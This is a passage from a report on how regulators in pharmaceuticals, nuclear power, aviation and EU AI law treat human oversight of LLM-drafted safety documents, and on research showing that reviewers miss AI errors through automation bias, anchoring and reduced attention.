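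Others have objected on economic grounds. In *LFF's Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22*, the life sciences consortium LifeFactFuture argues for case-by-case evaluation instead of blanket bans, saying the proposals would put European companies at a disadvantage to those in places such as the US. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether the output is reliable.

In response to the objections, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, said in May that the drafters would consider shifting the rule's focus (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*). The rule could depend on a model's effect on patients and products and on how well a company can reduce the risk, instead of on whether the model is deterministic.

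The agency then held a workshop, with an open session for experts on 30 June 2026 and a closed one for the drafters on 1 July. It focused mainly on guardrails, technical controls that block or flag bad output. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists questions the drafters still had to settle: how reliably guardrails stop hallucinations, how much human oversight a company still needs once it has them, and whether that oversight is enough. The drafters also raised the possibility that no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough for some critical decisions.

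Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that the ban may not be in the final annex, though he acknowledges that EMA has not announced this. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending the final text to the European Commission. In early November the annex was still a consultation draft. Until the final version appears, companies can plan only from the 2025 wording.

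Removing the ban would not by itself open the way for LLMs. Drapeau identifies four other parts of the draft that are hard to satisfy with a model that runs on a supplier's computers:

| What the draft requires | Drapeau's difficulty with LLMs | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Test data that nobody used to train the model | The company can't inspect the training data | Write new test cases after training has ended |
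| A record of which features led to each result | The model's explanation is only more output | None that is reliable for a large model |
| A confidence threshold, with an "undecided" flag below it | A likely sentence may be false | Test whether the scores separate right answers from wrong ones |
| Control over every change to the model | The supplier may change it unseen | Run a fixed copy on the company's own computers |

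The answers are not his. He thinks the independence of test data cannot be proved. That is too strong, because the draft allows a company to collect its test data after training is complete. The second of the four difficulties is the most serious, because if nobody can trace how a model reached a result, the people checking it have to judge it on other grounds.

### A reviewer who answers for the result

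The draft annex allows LLMs in non-critical work as long as staff with adequate qualifications and training are always responsible for making sure that the output suits its purpose. Any suitably trained employee could do this job. It does not require a "Qualified Person", the specific official who certifies each batch under EU medicines law.

Two further clauses in the draft cover models that advise a human decision-maker, where the company has reduced its testing of the model because a person will check the output. The company must describe that person's responsibility, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the person's training and consistency as it would for any other manual task. Depending on the stakes, the person may have to review or test every output. The clauses are meant for the deterministic models that the annex covers, but companies may also consider them for LLMs in non-critical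 work.

People who check every output can still miss errors. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved procedures. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then showed that the tool had never rated any deviation at one site as high-risk. Its training data came from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool didn't find familiar words such as "sterile", it gave a low or medium rating, and some of those ratings should have been high.

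The team could not have noticed earlier because the problem showed only in a long run of ratings, and reviewers were approving one item at a time. Suppose one deviation in ten at the site is truly high-risk. Five in a row without a high rating would occur by chance 59 per cent of the time, so a reviewer who sees this has no reason for suspicion. A run of 100 would occur by chance only about once in 38,000 times.

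The case partly supports another of ISPE's objections, that the clause on reviewing every output is too prescriptive. ISPE points to automated monitoring that alerts an expert when results look abnormal. Such monitoring might well have caught the packaging site's ratings. But it would not catch a single wrong rating among normal ones, so it cannot fully replace individual review. The client responded by requiring a formal assessment before anyone used the tool at a site it had not been trained on.

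The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already acted against a company for not reviewing AI-generated documents. On 2 April 2026 it sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab after inspecting its factory in Livonia. Manufacturing Chemist reports that the company had used AI agents to write drug specifications, operating procedures and master production records, and that its quality unit had not checked these documents before they were used. According to BioPharm International (2026), Purolea told the inspectors that it had used the agents to help it comply with FDA requirements.

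In its letter warning a drug manufacturer about its use of AI, the FDA relied on a long-standing regulation, 21 CFR 211.22(c). The regulation makes a company's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications, whether a person or an AI wrote them. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the letter did not mean that the agency was against AI. The letter clearly warns companies not to skip the review altogether, but it gives much less guidance to a company whose staff reviewed the documents and missed the errors.

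Nuclear law also relies on people's competence. Every British nuclear site licence carries standard, legally binding conditions. Condition 12 requires that only suitably qualified and experienced people carry out duties that may affect safety, and condition 14 requires adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. These conditions allow an operator to use an LLM to draft a safety case, but the operator has to show that competent people produced and assessed the result. A 2026 report on the British regulator's AI sandbox and two research reports commissioned by the regulator deal more directly with AI, but none of them is a formal position.

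*GSR Part 4*, the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) general standard on safety assessment, goes further by requiring people who did not carry out an assessment to verify it independently before the operator uses it or submits it to a regulator. IAEA standards bind the agency's own operations, but each country decides whether to adopt them.

This requirement raises the question of who counts as the author when an LLM drafts an analysis and an engineer corrects it. The safer reading is that the engineer is the author, because she worked from the model's text and the model can't take responsibility for it. A second engineer would then have to verify the analysis. A company might instead count the first engineer as the independent verifier, since she didn't write the draft. It could then replace the human author with an LLM, leaving one competent person to examine the work instead of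 two.

### Evidence in proportion to risk

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) covers AI that produces information about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It doesn't ban any type of model. The draft is not binding, and even final FDA guidance contains only recommendations.

The draft sets out seven steps. A company defines the question the model will help answer, defines the model's role, assesses the risk, plans how to show that the output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate. The risk depends on the model's influence, or how much its output counts relative to the other evidence, and on the consequence of a wrong decision.

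Two hypothetical examples show how this works. In the first, an AI model alone decides which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital for 24 hours. The model's influence is high because it decides alone, and the consequence of an error is high because the drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so the overall risk is high. In the second, an AI system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could also harm patients, but the factory separately measures the volume in a sample from each batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

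Engineers could apply the same reasoning to the fuel tank. The consequence of missing a cause of overflow is high whichever method they use to look for causes. The LLM's influence is also high if its list is the only hazard analysis. Its influence is low if a team completes its own HAZOP and then uses the LLM to look for extra causes, because the team's analysis does not depend on the LLM.

It is less clear how much a company should lower its estimate of the model's influence when an engineer only reads and approves the LLM's list. In the vial example, the second check is a physical measurement that produces new evidence. An engineer also adds evidence by checking each entry against the drawings, but adds little by just finding the list plausible. Lowering the estimate simply because someone signs the output would be a misuse of the method.

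The draft guidance doesn't address AI that helps to write a regulatory submission, provided this has no effect on patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. An LLM that corrects the grammar of a report falls outside the guidance, but one that leaves a side effect out of a summary has affected the evidence on safety. A company can't know whether a summary has omitted something until somebody compares it with the data.

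EMA and the FDA agree on some points. In January 2026 they issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). The principles include managing AI according to its risk throughout a product's life. They are recommendations too, and they do not resolve the disagreement over LLMs in manufacturing.

Nuclear regulators in Britain, the US and Canada took a similar approach in a 2024 joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They relate the attention an AI system needs to how autonomously it acts and what would happen if it failed. A drafting tool has little autonomy, but its errors could still be serious if they remain in the safety case, so low autonomy alone is not a good reason for light scrutiny.

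### The power to override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains the most detailed legal requirements for human oversight. It applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and is addressed mainly to providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name.

| Clause | What Article 14 requires | What it would mean for an LLM that drafts a HAZOP |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use | Engineers can follow and check the draft |
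| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse | The provider considers engineers who approve drafts unread |
| 14(3) | Oversight matches the risk, the autonomy and the context, through features built into the system, measures for the user to take, or both | Links to drawings in the tool, and a review procedure at the site |
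| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits and spot unexpected behaviour | Engineers know that the tool often misses shared causes |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output | Training or reminders |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Engineers know what a confidence score means |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output | Engineers can delete a row or discard the draft |
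| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt | Engineers can stop an agent that is editing files |
| 14(5) | For certain systems that identify people remotely, two competent people confirm each match before anyone acts on it | Not applicable |

A separate provision, Article 26, requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The addition of authority is important because an engineer who can reject a draft in theory may not be able to in practice if their manager has promised the document for Friday.

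The last two parts of clause 14(4) suit physical machines better than AI-written documents. Someone watching a robot needs a stop button because the robot may injure a person within seconds. A reviewer can easily override an AI-written HAZOP by deleting a row, but knowing which row to delete is hard. Parts (a) to (c) are more relevant to that problem, but they require only that the system *enable* people to understand and interpret it. A provider might comply with the part on automation bias by putting a warning on the screen, even if the warning doesn't change what anyone does.

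Article 14 requires a second check of each result only in 14(5), the two-person rule for remote identification, where a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion. The rule doesn't cover safety components, although a false result from one can cause deaths.

In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) draws finer distinctions in how people and AI divide work, using three levels. At level 1, the AI assists people by giving them information (1A) or helping them choose what to do (1B). At level 2, called teaming, the AI either carries out tasks that a person assigns and monitors (2A) or works with the person towards a shared goal, with each adjusting to the other (2B). At level 3, the AI acts largely on its own.

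EASA designed the levels for aviation systems in use, but they are also helpful for engineering tools. An LLM that suggests safeguards for an engineer to choose from resembles level 1B. An agent that revises a whole set of design documents while the engineer watches is closer to 2A. The same model can work at either level, so a company can't tell from the product's name how much oversight is needed. The levels also describe who is supposed to act and who is supposed to monitor, but they aren't evidence that the monitoring works.

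The concept paper is guidance. EASA began to turn its approach into rules in November 2025, when it opened a consultation on the first of two planned proposals, but a proposal imposes no duties.

### Does the AI Act cover a tool that only drafts?

An LLM that only drafts a safety case probably falls outside Article 14, which applies to high-risk AI. The Act treats two categories of AI as high-risk. The first is AI that is a product under certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, where the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The second is AI for a list of sensitive uses, where the relevant entry covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

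Both routes depend on the term "safety component". The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines this as a component of a product or AI system that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. An AI trip on a gas compressor could fit the definition. An LLM that drafts the compressor's safety case could also endanger people by failing, but it is not a component of the compressor, because it isn't installed there and the compressor runs without it.

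Drug companies make a similar argument about their research. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that their European association, EFPIA, expects most AI in medicines research to fall outside the high-risk rules, largely because the product laws listed in the Act do not regulate such software. EFPIA has an interest in that conclusion, and this report's reading of the definitions is also an interpretation, not a ruling.

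The answer could change with the use. If operators connected the same LLM to live pressure readings and relied on it to tell them when to shut the compressor down, it would look much more like a safety component. A company that uses a general-purpose model for a high-risk purpose can also become its provider under the Act and take on all of a provider's duties. But the Act exempts some systems on the list of sensitive uses if they only do preparatory or narrow procedural work and pose no significant risk.

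The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own EU safety laws, and the Commission is supposed to add the AI requirements to those laws later. Article 14 therefore doesn't apply directly even to an AI system that brakes a car.

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties in 2026. According to IntuitionLabs, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The delay makes little difference for a drafting tool, because the company's duties come from the rules on the tank, the reactor or the medicine, which are already in force.

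### How would anyone show that oversight works?

The texts differ widely in legal force, and the most specific ones tend to be the weakest:

| Text | Main demand | Legal force | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GMP Annex 22 | No LLMs in critical uses; trained staff responsible elsewhere | None while a draft | Final text due to the Commission by the end of the year |
| US rule 21 CFR 211.22(c) | Quality unit approves or rejects procedures and specifications | Binding | In force; applied to AI-written documents in April 2026 |
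| FDA guidance on AI evidence | Evidence in proportion to risk | Recommendation | Draft of January 2025 |
| British nuclear licence conditions | Competent people; proper production and assessment of safety cases | Binding | In force |
| IAEA *GSR Part 4* | Independent verification before use | Binding where a country adopts it | In force |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to understand, override and stop | Binding for high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
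| EASA's AI levels | Oversight suited to the division of work | Guidance | First rule proposal, November 2025 |
| CISA and partners' principles | No safety decisions by LLMs | Advice | Published December 2025 |

All of these texts leave people or companies responsible for the outcome, but none specifies how many errors a reviewer must catch. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but gives no measure of effectiveness. The nuclear rules require competence but don't distinguish being able to write a hazard analysis from being able to find the faults in one that an LLM wrote. Standards for qualifying engineering tools specify the required evidence more exactly, but they cover the tool rather than the person who reviews its output.

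The draft Annex 22 comes closest to requiring a test of the reviewer. It would have companies monitor whether people perform consistently, but consistency alone is not enough, because a reviewer who approves every document without reading it is also consistent. Records have a similar weakness. The quality team at the packaging site approved every rating, and an inspector with a complete file of those approvals could have confirmed that the reviews took place but not that the ratings were right.

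Another, more promising clause requires an AI model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. For a HAZOP, a company could apply this to the combined performance of the tool and the engineer who reviews its work. Suppose the tool gets 40 of 400 rows wrong and the engineer catches 32 of them, leaving eight errors. If a team working without AI usually leaves five, the new arrangement is worse, even though the engineer probably felt that the review had gone well.

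To make this comparison, the company would need the tool's error rate, the engineer's detection rate and the old team's error rate. Drapeau observes that most organisations have never measured how often their people make mistakes in the process they want to automate. Without that baseline, neither a company nor an inspector can tell whether the company meets the clause. The calculation also leaves out missed hazards.

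Drapeau proposes testing the person and the AI together. He bases the test on the media fill, in which staff at a sterile factory run the whole production process with a nutrient liquid in place of the drug. If microbes grow in the liquid, the run fails, whether the room or someone's technique was at fault. For AI, he would give reviewers output containing known errors, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, and see whether they find them under realistic time pressure. Passing would qualify that reviewer to use a particular version of a system for a particular task.

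This would produce the evidence that the regulations lack, but it would take a lot of work. By the 3/n rule, each reviewer would have to find 60 independent planted errors in a row on each task to support a miss rate below 5 per cent. With 20 reviewers and three tasks, the company would have to plant 3,600 errors. It would also have to repeat at least some of the testing whenever the supplier replaced the model. Pooling the reviewers' results would reduce the work, but a good average can hide a reviewer who misses half the errors, and that reviewer may be the one who signs the safety case.

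## Why do human reviewers miss AI errors?

Reviewers miss AI errors partly because the AI's output affects how they review. They may accept a wrong statement, overlook a problem that the tool did not mention, check less as the tool proves reliable, or adjust too little from the tool's first answer. Researchers call much of this automation bias. Most experiments come from medicine and aviation. There is little direct evidence from safety engineering, and the closest studies are of software developers reviewing code.

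### Planted errors and trained physicians

Knowing that an AI tool can be wrong does not reliably protect people from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

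The physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the three altered cases account for the whole gap, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Using the tool was optional, but about 70 per cent of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

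The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped. But even after 20 hours of training, the physicians made many more mistakes when the AI's advice was flawed, so an on-screen warning about automation bias would probably achieve little.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used ChatGPT-5.1 and again put errors into three of six recommendations. Physicians who also saw cues about the tool's accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone, so how a tool presents its output can make some difference.

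Safety engineers more often review a draft than diagnose a case. Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a similar task by having primary care physicians review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Some drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. Nobody knows whether engineers would do as badly, but if one missed the same share of errors in a 400-row HAZOP worksheet with 40 wrong rows, about 27 of them would remain.

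### Following wrong advice

Accepting a wrong statement is an error of commission. Researchers can measure it clearly when people first answer alone, then see the AI's answer and decide whether to change their own. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reports that clinicians in controlled clinical studies replaced a right answer with a wrong one at rates of 6 to 11 per cent.

Stein also describes a large randomised trial that Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, with clinicians from 13 US states. Accurate AI raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, from 73.0 to 61.7 per cent. Adding explanations to the biased output raised accuracy only to 63.9 per cent, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that this improvement was not statistically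 significant. In an older study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), residents read 57 per cent correctly alone and 48 per cent when shown computer readings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

Explanations may have helped so little because, although they give a reviewer more to check, they can also make a wrong answer persuasive. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Explanations written by an LLM raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. Both effects were larger than with a bare prediction, a heat map or a set of similar images. Xu said in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that, for a less experienced user, "the explanation itself may become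 part of the evidence".

Citations can also lead specialists to accept wrong AI answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an LLM's answer with its sources. They judged whether the sources supported the LLM's answer, and could change their own. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the LLM was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported the LLM.

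The LLM made these errors itself, and nobody randomly assigned which answers had convincing sources, so those 23 cases may simply have been harder. Trusting the citations was also generally reasonable, since the LLM was right on 93 per cent of the questions where most raters saw support and on 66 per cent of the others. But a wrong answer with a convincing source can still mislead a reviewer. Anyone who looked up the source for the highly enriched uranium in the Idaho State University draft would have found one, and might have approved the sentence.

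Intending to resist wrong automated advice does not reliably stop people from following it either. Stein describes cockpit simulations in which pilots followed wrong automated recommendations that contradicted their own earlier judgement and other available evidence. Some had said beforehand that they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but then did so in the simulator. A company therefore learns little by asking its engineers whether they would notice an AI error.

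### Overlooking what the tool did not flag

People make an error of omission when they fail to act on a problem because the tool did not flag it. A reviewer who makes this error when checking an AI-written hazard analysis fails to catch a hazard that the AI missed.

The best evidence from engineering comes from *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). The researchers planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and asked 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, to review the code. Each was to review one program from scratch, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers wrote the complete reviews themselves but told the developers they were automatically generated.

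Developers found a median of 50 per cent of the planted faults whether they worked from scratch or started from GPT-4's review, which already listed 42 per cent on average. If those who started from the review had found half of the faults GPT-4 missed, their total would have been about 71 per cent. They added only about 8 points out of a possible 58, or about one in seven of the missed faults. This calculation is rough because it mixes a mean with medians and because the faults GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find. One of those faults was a hexadecimal converter that used base 8 instead of base 16.

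The developers who started from GPT-4's review may have added so little because they mostly commented on the places it had already pointed out. They commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for those working from scratch, and kept 89 per cent of the issues it raised. They reported more faults overall, but the extra ones were minor. Starting from the AI review saved no time. It took an average of 56 minutes, compared with 42 from scratch, although the difference was not statistically significant.

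Tufano and colleagues tested an old model, and a current one would probably list more of the faults. Developers who received the complete list usually reported every planted fault, so people can review very well by following a tool that misses nothing. But a reviewer who examines only the listed items adds almost no protection against a hazard the tool missed.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to check independently. In a HAZOP, reviewers would then defer most on whether any rows are missing.

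### Attention and a reliable tool

People also check less when checking rarely finds anything. If an engineer spends five minutes on each row of a HAZOP, she has an error to find every 50 minutes on average when the tool gets 10 per cent of rows wrong, but only every eight hours or so when it gets 1 per cent wrong. Stein uses the term "learned carelessness" for the drop in checking that can follow. He warns that a review aid that is right 95 per cent of the time may do most damage once its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

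A better tool can still be worth having. Imagine that the engineer misses 20 per cent of the errors from the weaker tool and, because she has become less attentive, 80 per cent of those from the better one:

| In 400 rows | Weaker tool | Better tool, as planned | Better tool, with less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rows in the draft | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Share the engineer misses | 20% | 20% | 80% |
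| Wrong rows left | 8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

These percentages are invented, but they show the kind of mistake a company could make. It would still have fewer errors than before, but four times as many as it had planned for. As with the shared sensor in the fuel tank's fault tree, the tool's error rate and the reviewer's miss rate are not independent. The reviewer's attention depends on the tool's record, so a company can't safely multiply the tool's error rate by a miss rate measured with a worse tool.

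Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up trust in an experiment where 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the suggestions were always correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. These are among the largest effects in the literature. However, every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment doesn't show how much those suggestions contributed to the later errors. The AI system was also simulated.

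Telling reviewers that a text is AI-written may make them spend longer on it without making them more thorough. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 32 software practitioners reviewing code. People had written all the code, but some parts were labelled as LLM-generated. The practitioners looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60 per cent for complex code. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change. The study did not count the faults the practitioners found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

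### Starting from the AI's answer

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first information one receives. Psychologists often measure it by the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose an engineer estimates that an operator has 10 minutes to stop an overflow after the alarm sounds. The AI draft gives 30 minutes, and she settles on 20. Her weight of advice, the fraction of the gap she moved toward the AI's figure, is (20 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10), or 0.5. Moving halfway is sensible if the advice is independent of her own estimate and about as accurate. But if her first estimate was right, the time in the safety case is now twice what the operator has.

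*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how an AI system's suggestions affected the judgement of 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate in view. The AI improved their estimates on average, but they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one at a rate of about 7 per cent. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did, and its influence was stronger under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on it less.

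In ordinary review, the engineer usually reads the AI's draft before making an estimate of her own, so nobody can tell how much the draft has changed her judgment. Xu and colleagues found that even physicians tended to defer more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

A draft can also anchor reviewers to one way of seeing the problem, which Stein calls hypothesis narrowing. If an AI-written HAZOP attributes every overflow to a faulty instrument, the team may spend its meeting discussing which instruments could fail and never ask who plans the deliveries. Similarly, the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment mostly kept to the lines of code that the AI had flagged.

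People are bad at judging whether an AI system has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. The students could apparently tell that the AI had changed their answers, but not whether the changes were improvements.

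### Teams and accountability

Safety work usually passes through several people, but this catches more errors only if they don't all miss the same ones. If two reviewers each find half of the errors and work independently, together they miss a quarter. But if both check only the places the AI flagged, they find the same half, and the second review adds nothing.

According to Stein, experiments by Skitka and colleagues found that teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag, perhaps because each member assumed that somebody else had checked. The researchers also found that people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, while merely following a procedure did not give the same protection. A rule that somebody must sign each page may therefore not help much unless that person feels responsible for finding the errors.

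Training and culture also matter. In two incidents in 2003, operators of the US Patriot missile system fired on a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 because the system had classified them as threats, killing three people. Stein cites an analysis that attributes the incidents to unwarranted trust in the classification and to training that put too little emphasis on checking it. The incidents are evidence that an organisation can put people in charge of a system without preparing them to question it. They are a poor guide to how often document reviewers would make such a mistake, because the operators had far less time than anyone who reviews a safety case.

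### Does slow review help?

Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation in Washington, has made the most direct case about safety documents, focusing on people who use AI to review risk assessments, particularly at nuclear regulators. Such reviews can take months, and he accepts that this has advantages. Reviewers have time to think, several layers of staff can catch one another's mistakes, and having to justify a decision in writing makes people engage with the evidence.

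However, he argues that slow review also carries risks. Over months or years, staff may get used to a reliable tool and come to assume that nothing is wrong when it flags no problems. When a submission runs to thousands of pages, they have a strong reason to let the tool check it for completeness. They may lose the skills they would need to notice the tool's failures, and responsibility may become so widely shared that nobody checks. A record that repeats the AI's reasoning would only appear to be a review.

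Skitka and colleagues' experiments support the point about shared responsibility, at least in the laboratory. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented skill loss among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. An engineer who stops writing fault trees could plausibly also become worse at judging them, but the comparison is loose because colonoscopy is partly a manual and visual skill. The claim about habituation over years is the least tested of these claims, since most experiments last hours or days.

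Slow review may also be less of an advantage than it seems. Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure made the experts' errors larger but did not make the experts replace right judgements with wrong ones more often. Nuclear reviewers have deadlines too, so one with a large backlog may feel rushed even if the deadline is a year away.

Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear review is limited because such use of AI is so new, and presents his argument as a warning about plausible failures. The warning is reasonable, but neither it nor the medical figures show how many errors a nuclear reviewer will miss. Engineers have more time and more colleagues than the physicians in these trials, which should help them. But the evidence for a hazard may be spread over hundreds of drawings, while a physician's written case fits on a page or two.

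### How people do without AI

Unaided people miss a great deal too. The developers who reviewed code from scratch missed half of the planted faults, in programs of at most 528 lines. In most of the medical studies, people did better on average with AI that was usually right:

| Task | Right without AI | Right with AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing hospital patients, with accurate AI | 73.0% | 75.9 to 77.4% | Stein |
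| Chest pain cases, first patient group | 47% | 65% | Stein |
| Chest pain cases, second patient group | 63% | 80% | Stein |
| Dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | Chanda and colleagues |
| Skin conditions, primary care physicians | 11.5% | 33.0% | Xu and colleagues |
| Planted faults in code (median) | 50% | 50% | Tufano and colleagues |

The *JAMA* trial gives a rough idea of how often an AI tool can be wrong and still be useful. If good output adds 2.9 points to accuracy and bad output subtracts 11.3, the tool raises average accuracy as long as less than 20 per cent of its output is bad. If good output adds 4.4 points, the limit is 28 per cent. This estimate treats every error as equally harmful, which is a poor assumption in safety work, where one missed cause of overflow can matter more than a hundred badly worded rows.

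A low average rate of harm can also hide how often harm occurs when the tool is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which harm from pathologists adopting a wrong AI answer occurred in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 per cent. But the AI was wrong in just 120 of those observations, so about one wrong answer in ten did harm. A company that switched to a less accurate tool could not expect the overall rate to stay at 0.2 per cent.

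Experience helps, though the evidence is not entirely clear. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment did much better than the novices, but still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Xu and colleagues' finding that wrong AI advice had almost no effect on 153 primary care physicians is weak evidence that expertise protects people, because those physicians were right only 11.5 per cent of the time without AI and so had few right answers to lose. Better evidence from the same study is that 320 medical students deferred to the AI more often than the physicians did on the same task. An engineer who knows the plant well should therefore review an AI draft better than a newcomer would, which makes the possible loss of skills more worrying.

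Adding a person does not always improve on the AI's own answer either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials, published from 2024 to 2026, in which physicians working with an LLM did not automatically do better than the LLM alone. The trials used cases with known answers, on which a strong model can do very well. They are weaker evidence about a new plant, where the model may lack information that the engineers have.

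One reason is that people also reject good advice. In Chanda and colleagues' data, the physician was wrong at first and the LLM was right in 171 decisions, and in 61 of these the physician did not adopt the LLM's answer. Physicians gave up a right answer after wrong advice in only 17 decisions. They therefore ended up with more wrong answers from trusting the LLM too little than from trusting it too much. In a HAZOP, which mistake is worse would depend on the entry, because an engineer who accepts an imaginary cause of overflow may waste money on a safeguard, while one who dismisses a real cause leaves the tank without a safeguard against it.

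## Should the engineer or the AI go first?

For open-ended work such as finding hazards, the engineer should usually go first, because people who start from an AI draft tend to search only the areas it covers. But nobody seems to have tested this properly in safety engineering. The most detailed argument for putting the engineer first rests on a mathematical model with assumed numbers, and experiments in other fields have found mixed results. The argument also weakens as the AI gets better.

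### Four ways to divide the work

Siddique models four arrangements for a hazard analysis. He scores each by the share of real safety issues that the final analysis contains. He assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85 per cent of them (q_h = 0.85) and that the AI finds 65 per cent (q_AI = 0.65).

In the first arrangement, the AI drafts the analysis and an engineer reviews it. Siddique regards this as the usual practice, and thinks four effects make the engineer worse at finding what the draft omits:

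| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| α_frame | Share of possible issues the engineer still considers after the draft has framed the problem | 0.8 |
| β | Share of her effort left for searching beyond the draft | 0.3 |
| η_disagree | Share of her own extra findings that she keeps, although the AI did not list them | 0.7 |
| γ | Share of the normal time that managers still allow | 0.6 |

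Multiplied together, these come to about 0.10, so the reviewer keeps only a tenth of her normal ability to find missing issues. With k reviewers, the formula is:

share found = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × [1 − (1 − α_frame × β × η_disagree × γ × q_h)^k]

A single reviewer finds 8.6 per cent of the issues that the AI missed. Together, the AI and the reviewer find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086, or 68 per cent, of all issues, which is 17 percentage points less than the engineer would have found without AI.

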